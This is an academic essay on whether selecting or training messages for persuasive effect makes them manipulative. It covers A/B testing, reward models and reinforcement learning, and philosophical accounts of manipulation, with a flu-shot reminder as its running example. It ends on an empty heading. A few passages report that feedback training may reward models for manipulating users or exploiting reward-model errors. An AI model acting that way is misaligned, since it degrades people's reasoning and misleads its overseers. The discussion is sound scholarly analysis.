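# Whether optimizing messages for persuasive effect makes them manipulative

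## Message testing, machine optimization and what counts as manipulation

Message testing means sending different versions of a message to different parts of an audience, measuring which has the most effect, and using that one. Election campaigns test fundraising appeals, health agencies test appointment reminders, and online shops test product pages. AI developers have added automated forms of message testing. A language model, which is a program trained on large collections of writing to produce text, drafts the versions. Software then either picks among them or adjusts the model to produce more messages like the effective ones.

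All of these methods need a persuasion metric, a number that measures how much a message influenced its audience, such as a shift in stated opinion or a count of clicks, votes, donations or vaccinations. The metric doesn't show why people responded. A mother who comes for a flu shot because a text told her the clinic was open late counts the same as one who comes because a text made her feel like a bad parent. Critics conclude that a sender who chooses words by such a metric manipulates people, even when the words are true, relevant and well argued. Their opponents reply that a true and relevant sentence does not wrong the reader, however the sender chose it.

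### From a metric to a message

The simplest method is the A/B test. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes the usual commercial form, in which a company randomly assigns users to its current product or a changed one and compares a primary metric between the groups, often the share of users who buy. The relative lift is the rate with the new version divided by the rate with the old one, minus one. If 10 percent of patients turn up after the old reminder and 11 percent after the new one, the lift is 10 percent. Because patients were randomly assigned to the two texts, a gap in attendance too large for chance to explain must come from the text.

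An A/B test needs someone to write the variants, feedback from real recipients, and a rule for when to stop. In the textbook procedure, as *Profit over Proxies* (2025) describes it, the experimenter calculates the sample size beforehand, typically for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at a 5 percent significance level, waits until the sample is complete, and runs a single statistical test. Many experimenters look at the results early and stop when they like what they see. Simulations in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024) show that this substantially raises the rate of false positives, in which the experimenter declares a winner although the versions do equally well.

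When a sender tests many variants at once, the version that comes out on top may do worse once adopted, another problem, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses as the winner's curse. Suppose a clinic sends 20 different texts to 500 patients each, and each text has a true attendance rate of 10 percent. By luck alone, the best group will show about 12.5 percent on average. When the clinic then sends that text to everybody, attendance falls back to 10 percent. Some messages that senders chose "because they work" therefore work no better than the ones they rejected.

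Best-of-n search takes the contest away from the audience. A person or a language model produces n candidates, something scores each one, and the sender uses the candidate with the top score. The choice of n doubles as the stopping rule. Nobody can show a thousand drafts to real patients, so the score usually comes from a stand-in called a reward model, which has learned to predict how people will rate or respond to a text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices on the assumption that

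$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two messages with equal scores are expected to split their comparisons evenly, while a message that scores one point higher than another is expected to win 73 percent of them. These predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding a hundred to every score doesn't change them.

That method uses approval as its feedback, but the mathematics also works with other signals. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to train a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a reward model. It predicted how far each reply would shift the other person's belief, and they used those predictions to choose among candidate replies.

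Reinforcement learning goes a step further and changes the writer. The developer adjusts the language model so that drafts with a high reward become more probable, scores a fresh batch of drafts, and adjusts again. Left to itself this can carry a model a long way from sensible prose, so developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues give the solution that this trade-off aims at:

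$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

On the right, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting model would write text $y$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each text's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\tau$ at 0.5, if one text scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7.4. A larger $\tau$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty also helps guard against errors in the reward model, which only approximates human judgment. Liu and colleagues point out that a model under strong pressure to score well may learn to exploit those errors. The developer also decides how many rounds of training to run. In best-of-n search, the risk is similar as n grows, because with enough drafts the reward model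 will badly overrate at least one.

### Four words for influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is the kind that relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the case survives the listener's scrutiny. For example, a doctor might explain to a patient why flu is riskier for people with asthma. Coercion makes one of a person's options unbearable without affecting their reasoning, as when an employer will dismiss anyone who hasn't had a flu shot. Deception deliberately causes a false belief, as when a clinic with a full refrigerator announces that it has only ten doses left.

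Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it as influencing someone toward a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, but say that researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from legitimate influence. One difficulty is that this description excludes cases where the person knows what is happening. If a son sulks until his mother gets her flu shot, she understands exactly what he is doing and why, yet most people would say that he manipulated her.

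No definition of manipulation is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and identifies problems with each. Graphic warnings about smoking can work without giving smokers any new information, yet few people call them manipulative. Manipulation can also take the form of emotional blackmail, which need not involve a trick, or pure misdirection, which involves no pressure. Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them necessary, with no clear boundary between cases. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to name the feature that provoked the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence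 is a problem.

### The flu-shot text

For a message that somebody has tested or optimized, the disagreement narrows to whether the history of the message counts. Suppose a clinic sends its patients this text:

> Free flu shots at Mill Road until 8 pm, no appointment needed.

In one version, a nurse wrote the reminder because she thought patients would want to know about the offer. In a second, the staff wrote 20 variants, tried them on random groups of patients, and sent this one to everybody else because the group that received it came in most often. In a third, a language model wrote it after a developer trained the model on attendance figures from earlier reminders, and nobody at the clinic compared it with other messages. The offer is real in all three versions, and the patient reads the same words.

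A rival variant reads, "Still no flu shot? Shame on you for putting your family at risk." It leaves out the time and the place. If it brings people in, it does so because they want to be rid of an unpleasant feeling. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives a similar example, a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and responds, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal."

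It is natural to call the shaming text manipulative, but even that claim needs some argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, thinks it incorrect to call public campaigns manipulative because they instill a healthy fear of smoking or of texting while driving. Much depends on whether the feeling fits the facts. A mass text reaches patients who have simply been busy, for whom shame is unwarranted, and patients whose allergies rule out the vaccine, for whom it is even less warranted.

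The nurse never considered the shaming text. It may well have been one of the clinic's 20 variants, and the trained model could perhaps have written it if earlier attendance figures had favored that tone. Accounts of manipulation disagree about how much this difference matters. On a process-based account, whether the flu text is manipulative depends at least partly on how and why the sender chose it, so the same text can be manipulative if it won the clinic's test but not if the nurse chose it. On a message-based account, it depends only on what the text says and does to its recipient, so only the shaming variant might be manipulative. A mixed account, which is a moderate process-based one, gives weight to both, so a careless choice might make a borderline message manipulative but not a plainly good one. Klenk's indifference account, on which manipulators choose a means of influence without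 caring whether it helps people see their reasons, is process-based. An account on which a message is manipulative only if it tricks its reader into a faulty belief or feeling is message-based.

If a message's history helps determine whether it is manipulative, one must also decide whose attitudes count. Noggle raises this difficulty for campaign advertisements, which may be the work of dozens of people. The attitudes that matter could be those of everyone involved, of the majority, or only of whoever signed off. The employee who wrote the winning flu text may have meant only to inform, while the manager who ordered the test wanted attendance and the software that ranked the 20 variants had no attitude at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists possible verdicts on an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whatever raises a target behavior. One could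 drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate, though according to the entry many readers will probably dislike both options. One could say that the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense. Or one could say that the manipulation lies in a lack of concern for how the influence works, either in the system's own operation or in a designer who took too little care.

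### Three questions that need separate answers

People who argue about tested messages often conflate three questions: whether the message is manipulative, whether the sender acted wrongly, and whether the method tends to produce manipulative messages.

Philosophers have long distinguished whether an act is manipulative from whether it is wrong. In the standard example, an interrogator tricks or pressures a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. He manipulates her, and most people think he does right. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it. If that is correct, a shaming text that helped to stop a deadly outbreak could be both manipulative and justified. The clinic could also wrong its patients without manipulating them, by sending the plain text to people who had asked for no more messages or by using their medical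 records for the test without permission. Evidence that the shaming text raised vaccination therefore bears on whether sending it was justified, not on whether it was manipulative.

The third question is what share of the messages a procedure selects is manipulative, and whether that share is larger than among the candidates it started from. Evidence can settle this question in a way that it cannot settle the other two. To measure the share, a researcher has to judge messages by their content, for example by whether they make false claims or appeal to undeserved guilt. If being selected for effect were enough to make a message manipulative, the share among selected messages would be 100 percent by definition.

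Whether optimization produces manipulative messages depends on the pool of candidate messages and the metric used to choose among them. If a clinic removes shaming texts before testing, the test cannot select one. Klenk mentions web tools that run an A/B test and automatically install the winning design, which may turn out to be a dark pattern, an interface that traps or misleads its users, even though nobody set out to build one. For language models, Bengio and colleagues report that current training on human feedback may reward a model for manipulating users, and that training on whether the user was convinced can increase persuasive effect further.

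A more persuasive message is not necessarily more manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. They measured separately how often a model used manipulative cues and how far participants changed their beliefs or behavior, and found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the change. They call the harm in using such cues "process harm", where "process" means how the model works on the person during the conversation, not how a developer selected the model's output. On this evidence, the clinic's staff could not infer from a rise in attendance alone that the texts had become more manipulative, and a count of shaming phrases would be a poor guide to how many patients came in.

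## Arguments that judge a message by how it was chosen

A process-based account can start from the philosopher Claudia Mills's remark in *Politics and Manipulation* (1995) that a manipulator judges reasons and arguments "not by their quality but by their efficacy". On this view, an honest persuader cares whether an argument is sound, while a manipulator cares only whether it works and is willing to use a bad argument if it works better. A clinic that sends whichever text message gets the highest attendance, and considers nothing else, seems to choose its messages as a manipulator would.

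Mills herself drew a narrower conclusion, that manipulation means knowingly passing off bad reasons as good ones. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, finds a tension between this definition and the remark about efficacy. People who care only about what works will use a good reason whenever one works best, and then they aren't passing anything off. If the remark is right, it should be possible to manipulate somebody with a sound argument.

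### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin argues against the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities, meaning the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's values and act on the result. He considers several possible meanings of "bypasses or subverts" and offers counterexamples to the view under each.

The view that manipulation always bypasses reasoning completely is the easiest to rule out. A candidate who doubts God's existence quotes Scripture to religious voters so that they will think he is like them. He needs them to reason, since they have to draw that inference themselves. Manipulators also don't have to interfere with reasoning, for example by stirring up fear. A doctor who wants a patient to turn down a treatment can truthfully tell her that 10 percent of people don't survive it, instead of saying that 90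 percent do. He takes advantage of a cognitive bias that she already had.

To cover the doctor, the defender can say that manipulation stops the rational capacities from serving their function, which is to help people reach their own ends given what they already believe and value. Gorin replies with a case he calls Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, looks up the best arguments for atheism and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James exploited no bias, and Jacques acted in line with his own beliefs and values. If James manipulated him, as seems right, the definition leaves out a real case of manipulation.

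One can answer that Jacques still went wrong, because the absence of God isn't a good reason to die. On this wider definition, rational capacities are supposed to lead people to do what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. Gorin has two cases against this definition. In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In Global Warming, Candidate Green runs for president solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she centered her campaign on that, so she consults polling experts, adopts the most popular position on every other issue whether or not she agrees with it, argues persuasively for these positions, and wins. Most of her voters oppose the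 emissions policies she then puts in place. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions were also the correct ones, so her voters had good reasons and acted on them, but he still thinks she manipulated them.

Global Warming is the closest of these cases to message testing, because polls decide what Green argues for. But Green also hides what her candidacy is for, just as the speaker in Trust Me hides the lie he is preparing, so a reader who thinks that they manipulate people may be reacting to the concealment rather than the polling. If Green had told voters that emissions were her only real concern and that she had taken the rest of her platform from polls, she would have chosen her positions in the same way, but the charge of manipulation would be much weaker. The flu clinic is more like this franker Green, because it wants patients to get flu shots and tells them so in its text.

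A case in Gorin's working draft *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* fits better. Carlos, who has had a poor performance review, tells his boss that her reorganization of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said the same if he had thought the work incompetent. Even here, Gorin thinks part of the problem is that Carlos hides why he says it. He proposes that manipulation in general fails to track reasons. He contrasts the manipulator with someone who notices, halfway through persuading you, that her argument is unsound. She will typically stop, even if you are happy to go along with it, because she wants you to be convinced for the right reasons. The corresponding question for the clinic is whether it would withdraw its most effective text if it discovered that Mill Road closes at six.

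### The indifference account

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a politician with no secret program like Green's. Her voters care about the environment, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she doesn't care about the environment at all. Noggle's trickery account, on which manipulators try to induce beliefs, desires or emotions that they themselves regard as faulty, has trouble with her, because there is nothing faulty about accepting a good argument for a true conclusion. Klenk concludes that her fault lies in what she fails to care about. He sets two conditions for influencing people without manipulating them:

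1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the recipient, the influencer would have used a different one.
2. If the influencer used the method, it would reveal reasons to the recipient.

Anyone who breaks either condition is manipulating. Influence is reason-revealing if it makes people more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognize those reasons. It isn't enough that they happen to do the right thing. Pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons, as arguments can. A photograph of a crowded flu ward might help a patient with asthma grasp a risk that she had known only as a number.

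Influence can be manipulative even when the person using it wants a good outcome. Klenk discusses a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that children will eat more of the healthy items. The manager wants what is good for the children, but the arrangement works whether or not they see any reason to eat salad. Klenk counts it as manipulation.

Taken literally, the two conditions give the wrong result in some odd cases. Klenk imagines that people can influence Mr. Spock only by sending him written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so by the first condition nobody could manipulate him. Klenk adds the second condition to avoid that result, but a proof satisfies it too, so someone who would have flattered Spock if he could have been flattered still doesn't count as manipulative. The conditions also wrongly count a doctor as manipulative when she chooses her words purely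 to inform a patient who, unknown to her, doesn't understand the language.

Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) avoids both problems by defining manipulation as influence that pursues a goal through means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. On this definition, the would-be flatterer manipulates, because he sends proofs only for lack of anything else, and the doctor doesn't.

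On this version, manipulation doesn't require anyone to intend anything. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, whose function is to keep people watching. Viewers' reasons for watching a video don't help explain why the system offers it. This suggests that when dozens of people and a piece of software produce a message, we can ask what explains the choice of message rather than whose attitudes count. Klenk dropped his earlier word "careless", which made people think of laziness, though manipulators may plan with great care.

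### What the account implies for a tested text

The clinic wrote 20 variants and sent the one with the best attendance. If the shaming text was among them, and the staff would have sent it had it won, the clinic breaks the first condition, even though the text it sent gives the hours and the place.

A message chosen for its effect can still meet the first condition. Suppose patients came because the text told them the clinic was open late. If the text had left that out, it would have lost and the clinic would have sent something else, as the condition requires. The same is true of the politician if her voters respond only to good arguments. To get Klenk's verdict, we have to hold the effect fixed and ask whether the clinic would have sent a text that revealed no reasons but still won, which it would have. The later version needs no such adjustment, because patients' reasons explain the clinic's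 choice only through their effect on attendance.

The same judgment applies to a language model trained only on attendance figures. The usual penalty for diverging from the starting model doesn't change this, because the starting model may or may not tend to give people reasons.

Now suppose that the staff review the 20 variants before the test. They remove the shaming text, a text that falsely claims that doses are running out, and six others that mislead or play on a cognitive bias, then test the remaining 12. The clinic would not have sent the shaming text, no matter how many people it might have brought in. If each of the 12 tells patients something relevant to their decision, the clinic appears to meet both conditions, even though it chose which text to send based on attendance.

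The later version is a slightly harder case. The vetting explains why the clinic sent one of these 12 texts rather than a shaming one, while attendance explains why it sent this one rather than the other 11. The purpose of revealing reasons need not explain the second choice as well. If it had to, a nurse who picks the shorter of two equally informative texts because it fits on the screen would be a manipulator, which is absurd. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice, and a rule that excludes eight of 20 candidates seems decisive enough.

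He also mentions a possibly stricter test, which compares the chosen method with the one that someone trying to reveal reasons would pick. Suppose that person would have sent a variant explaining why flu is riskier for people with asthma, but the clinic passed it over for a text with slightly higher attendance. The comparison would then count against the clinic, even if it had vetted its messages. The choice of standard matters in practice because, on the looser one, the process-based objection applies only where a sender would have used any message that worked, which excludes most careful message testing.

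Even on the looser standard, the clinic has to do more than remove bad messages from the pool. "See you at Mill Road?" misleads nobody and plays on no bias, but it gives no reason to come, so somebody has to check that each text offers one. The rule must also hold under pressure, because the conditions concern what the clinic would have done. If a manager would have reinstated the shaming text after a bad month, the clinic fails the first condition even if no bad month occurs. And if the staff vet their texts only because a lawyer fears complaints, the clinic meets the two conditions, but the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain its choice.

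### Bullshit and strategic speech

This idea most resembles Harry Frankfurt's account in *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth because he wants you to believe something false, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purpose. What he says may well be true. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) draws the same parallel, with people's reasons in place of the truth. The comparison also favors choosing from a vetted pool, because a press officer who picks the most flattering line from a list cleared by a fact-checker, and who would never use any other, isn't indifferent to truth.

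The parallel has a limit, because someone who hears a true remark from a bullshitter still learns something true. Klenk separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and he holds that a person's behavior is manipulated only when an injustice explains it. His example is Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. Even if she had been, and Othello's belief were true, he could still complain about how he came by it. The flu patient has less to complain about. Iago planted false evidence, whereas the clinic gave its correct opening hours, and those hours explain her visit without reference to the clinic's indifference. A clinic may therefore be able to act manipulatively without anyone being manipulated.

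Jürgen Habermas draws a different distinction in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He contrasts speech aimed at understanding, in which speakers make claims that listeners are free to question and want agreement on the merits, with speech aimed at success, in which speakers use words to bring about a result. A text chosen for its effect on attendance seems to be the second kind, whether or not it was vetted. But Habermas doesn't treat all speech aimed at success as manipulation. An open threat, for example, aims at success without deceiving anyone. For him, manipulation also requires the speaker to let the listener believe that both are after understanding. Patients presumably know that a clinic sends reminders to get them to come in. Candidate Green fits his description better, and so does a chatbot that seems to talk a question through with people after its developer has trained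 it to shift their opinions.

### Leaving out inconvenient facts

So far the question has been why a sender included something. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, looks at why people leave things out. His example is Anna, who defends abortion rights in a conversation with Bob and avoids mentioning certain true facts about fetal development, because she thinks that he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

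1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. She sincerely believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows a true fact that she suspects the other person would take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves the fact out, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

Breakey thinks Anna wrongs Bob even if all her arguments are sound, because he hasn't agreed to hear a selection of arguments, she has decided for him what his reasoning can handle, and any choices he bases on that selection are less his own. Breakey also offers a "sunlight test", according to which rational manipulation works only as long as the other person doesn't know about it.

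Discarding the losing variants of a flu text is usually not a case of this. Most losing variants put the same facts in a different order or open with a different greeting, and dropping them hides nothing. The harder case is a variant that adds "Your arm may be sore for a day or two" and loses. If the staff simply send the winner, nobody has left out the line for fear of misleading patients, so the fourth condition is not met. Breakey also accepts lack of space as a reason for leaving things out, and a text message has little room.

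But the test changes what the staff know. Beforehand they may not have known how patients would take the line about sore arms. Afterwards they have some evidence that it keeps people away, though patients may just dislike longer texts. If the staff decide that patients exaggerate the problem, and so leave the line out of every later reminder, they meet the third and fourth conditions. Lack of space is then a poor excuse because, as Breakey points out, a persuader who sends repeated messages will at some point have room. It is less clear whether they meet the fifth condition. Voters expect campaign advertisements to be one-sided, but patients may expect more from a clinic. Breakey treats doctors as an ambiguous case, because patients may expect them to keep to medical science and also, given informed consent rules, to mention anything that would matter to the patient's decision.

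If the missing line gives a real reason not to come, such as a warning for people with certain allergies, the clinic isn't protecting anyone from a mistake by leaving it out. Breakey's definition doesn't cover this omission, because it covers only facts that the persuader thinks would mislead, but he says that conduct outside the definition may still be wrong.

The argument for vetted pools has a gap. Staff who check texts one at a time may approve both the variant that mentions a sore arm and the one that doesn't, since neither contains a misleading statement. If mentioning drawbacks lowers attendance, the test will keep picking texts that omit them, all of which passed the check. Vetting would have to cover what the clinic leaves out over the whole campaign.

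Some philosophers defend omissions of this kind. Stephen John, whom Breakey discusses, argues that climate scientists can justifiably conceal some of their ordinary working practices, because laypeople have a false picture of how science works and would wrongly lose confidence in its results. In his view, experts owe the public whatever will serve its interest in knowing the truth. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as things to manage. He also worries that, in practice, people who form a belief without knowing the evidence against it may abandon it when they learn of that evidence, and may stop trusting the person who withheld it. A mild example is a patient who wakes up with a sore arm that nobody had warned them about.

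### Posters, lessons and closing speeches

Some process-based accounts clearly count ordinary honest communication as manipulation, which is a problem for them. One popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk notes that if "hidden" covers how a message was produced, every AI-written text is manipulative unless it is labeled as AI-written. The flu reminder from the language model would then be manipulative merely because the clinic didn't mention the model.

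Klenk gives the example of a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine. On his account, she can avoid manipulating passersby without caring about the interests of every one of them. Under the definitions in Gorin's draft, by contrast, a marketer who is moved only by sales, and not at all by the reasons people have for taking the medicine, manipulates them even if those reasons are excellent.

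On Klenk's account, too, the marketer could easily count as manipulative. Many marketers would replace the list of benefits with a photograph of a happy couple if the photograph sold more. Any marketer who would do this breaks the first condition, even if her poster stays the same. Whether she manipulates passers-by therefore depends on facts about her that they can't see, and defenders of message-based accounts object to this.

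A teacher who tries several explanations of fractions and keeps the one that works may be selecting for understanding itself. If "works" means that pupils can solve unfamiliar problems and say why the method is right, the best explanation is the one that reveals the most reasons to them, and she has done nothing wrong. If it means only that they get the right answers on a quiz, she might keep a rhyme that none of them understands. By Klenk's conditions she would then be manipulating them, though he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He suggests that parents often manipulate small children without doing anything objectionable, and that this becomes less acceptable as children become better able to respond to reasons.

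A defense lawyer is the hardest of the three cases. She picks the arguments that she expects to sway the jury, and she would use a weak one if it worked and the rules allowed it. That breaks the first condition, so on Klenk's account she manipulates the jurors, even if her arguments are excellent. Klenk can add that manipulation is wrong only where the norms of the setting call for persuasion, and the norms of a trial permit a good deal of one-sided advocacy. Breakey would say that she isn't engaged in rational manipulation, because jurors know that she will present only her client's side. Readers who find it odd to call her a manipulator have a reason to doubt the indifference account. Those who accept the label have to admit that calling someone a manipulator no longer accuses them of doing wrong. A critic of the clinic's untargeted search for the best text would then still need to show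 that patients are owed something that jurors are not.

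## The identical-message objection and accounts that judge the message itself

Passers-by read the same honest poster whether or not the marketer would have swapped it for a photograph. Similarly, patients read the same flu text whether the nurse wrote it, the clinic's test picked it or the trained model produced it.

According to the identical-message objection, these different origins can't by themselves make one of the texts manipulative and another not. The argument has eight steps:

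1. The three texts have the same words and reach patients in the same circumstances, so they say the same thing and do the same thing to patients.
2. Whether a text is manipulative depends only on what it says and what it does to the person who receives it.
3. So either all three texts are manipulative or none of them is.
4. The nurse's text isn't manipulative.
5. So the tested text and the language model's text aren't manipulative either.
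6. A clinic manipulates patients by sending a text only if the text is manipulative.
7. A way of choosing texts is manipulative only if the clinic manipulates patients with the texts it chooses in that way.
8. So the clinic did nothing manipulative by testing its texts or by training a model on attendance.

Steps 3, 5 and 8 follow from the others, and few people would dispute step 4. Step 1 is true as long as patients don't know how the clinic chose the text, since a patient who knew would be reading it in different circumstances. A critic of testing therefore has to reject step 2, 6 or 7. Step 2 states the message-based account, so it is only as good as the available explanations of what makes a message manipulative.

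### Faults in the influence itself

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to adjusting a person's psychological levers, which are belief, desire and emotion. On his account, beliefs should be true and people should attend to the relevant ones, desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. A manipulator tries to move someone further from these ideals.

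A message can be manipulative without saying anything false. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. His reminder is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. The shaming flu text has a similar fault, because the shame is often undeserved. A reader can see this fault without knowing how the clinic chose the text.

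Even so, Noggle's account is only partly message-based, because it depends on what the influencer regards as faulty. A nurse who sincerely believes that skipping a flu shot is shameful doesn't manipulate anyone by sending the shaming text. A manager does manipulate patients if he thinks the shame is unwarranted and sends the same text because it brings them in. Noggle therefore can't accept the whole objection, since he allows that one person may manipulate by sending a text while another sends the same text without manipulating. But testing makes no difference on his account. If the staff think all 20 variants are fair to patients, they can send the winner without manipulating anybody.

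Noggle has since widened the theory to cover pressure as well as trickery. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses its four main elements. The central idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that manipulators work by getting people to make mistakes. A trick gets someone to adopt a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets her to act against her own judgment about what is best. For example, a patient with a fever may think she should stay in bed but go to the clinic to stop its daily reminders. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is still an open question.

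Other philosophers don't make manipulation depend on the sender's attitude. On Anne Barnhill's definition, manipulation is direct influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals in ways that are typically not in her interest, or probably aren't in the situation. The sincere nurse who sends the shaming text is then a manipulator, because undeserved shame is typically bad for people, even when it gets them to do something healthy. Allen Wood describes forms of manipulation that work by pressure, and he wants the word "manipulation" to refer to objective facts about a situation instead of expressing disapproval. How hard a clinic presses its patients is one such fact. A patient who gets a reminder every morning until she books is under the same pressure whether a nurse or software set the schedule.

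El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish two kinds of persuasive output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer. Rationally persuasive output does this through facts, reasons and evidence, as rational persuasion does for Akbulut and colleagues. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade a person's decision-making. The definitions also cover text that a person copies from a model and sends, so they apply to the clinic with the trained model. Optimizing for attendance makes a text more likely to change what patients do, but it doesn't settle how the text does so, which is where the two kinds differ.

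Some true sentences count as manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, cites research on people who asked to go ahead of someone waiting at a copying machine. They succeeded much more often when they gave a reason, and "because I have to make some copies" worked as well as "because I'm in a rush". Everyone in that line has copies to make, so the phrase works only because it sounds like a reason. An A/B test of different requests could easily have selected it.

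El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to draw in practice, because one speaker often does both. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. A flu text that gives the opening hours and then adds "Don't let your family down" mixes the two in a similar way.

### What people would endorse on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, compares what a message leads people to believe or choose with what they would want to believe or choose under what he calls semi-ideal conditions. He does not ask how the message works on the mind. A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to a question or choice and has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well. He wants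 a standard that researchers could at least approximate by giving real people the information and the time and seeing what they conclude.

A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under these conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behavior further from the behavior she would endorse. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a flu shot would keep her from getting sick this winter, and that she would say 50 percent after reading all the evidence. A text that moves her to 45 percent isn't deceptive, but one that moves her to 20 percent is. A text that moves her to 80 percent is also deceptive, because 80 is further from 50 than 30 is. A persuasion metric that measures only increased belief in the vaccine would give that last text the highest score.

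Tarsney has two reasons for leaving the speaker's thoughts and intentions out of his account. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs and intentions, and a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also doubts definitions that depend on whether a speaker bypasses deliberation, because a source can be so trustworthy that people simply take its word, as most patients who read the clinic's opening hours probably do.

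Tarsney's standard depends on what people themselves would endorse, and he chose it partly to rule out paternalism. If manipulation meant leading people away from what is good for them, an AI system could hide a vaccine's side effects from patients who would otherwise overreact to them, without manipulating them. On his standard, a text that gets patients to come in by omitting the sore arm is manipulative if they would have stayed home had they known about it and stood by that decision, even if they would have been better off with the shot.

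The standard also has awkward consequences for an honest text. A reminder about free shots leads a patient away from the choice she would endorse with full information if she doesn't know that her allergies rule out the vaccine. The reminder then counts as manipulative toward her, though the nurse wrote it in good faith. Tarsney can avoid that verdict on the nurse because he proposes his definitions only for AI output, which he thinks should meet stricter standards than people do. His reasons include that AI systems can write personalized messages for millions of people and that users may come to trust them too much. The nurse's text and the language model's identical text therefore face different tests. Tarsney uses a text's origin to decide whether the standard applies, then applies it by looking only at the text's effects. This is consistent, because a regulator can have good reason to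 hold machines to a stricter rule even if a particular machine-written text does its reader no more harm than a human one.

All these accounts may miss manipulation that causes no fault in its target's thinking. Cohen describes a beggar who follows families around until he finds one he can corner. He asks the father for money in an expensive chocolate store, when the father is in no hurry, already has a hand in his pocket, and has his children watching. The father, who often gives to charity, gives in line with his own values. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated him, although none of the father's beliefs, desires or emotions fell short of an ideal. Clinics can also test when to send a text. If parents respond best to a reminder that arrives while they stand at the school gate with other parents, the clinic can use that moment much as the beggar used the chocolate store.

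The beggar case is a bigger problem for Noggle and Tarsney than for the identical-message objection, which compares messages received in the same circumstances. A text that arrives at the school gate and one that arrives at home in the evening are received in different circumstances. Someone who counts pressure as manipulation can add that the father would have been embarrassed to refuse in front of his children, which is a fact about the influence rather than the beggar's planning.

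### Blaming the sender and not the text

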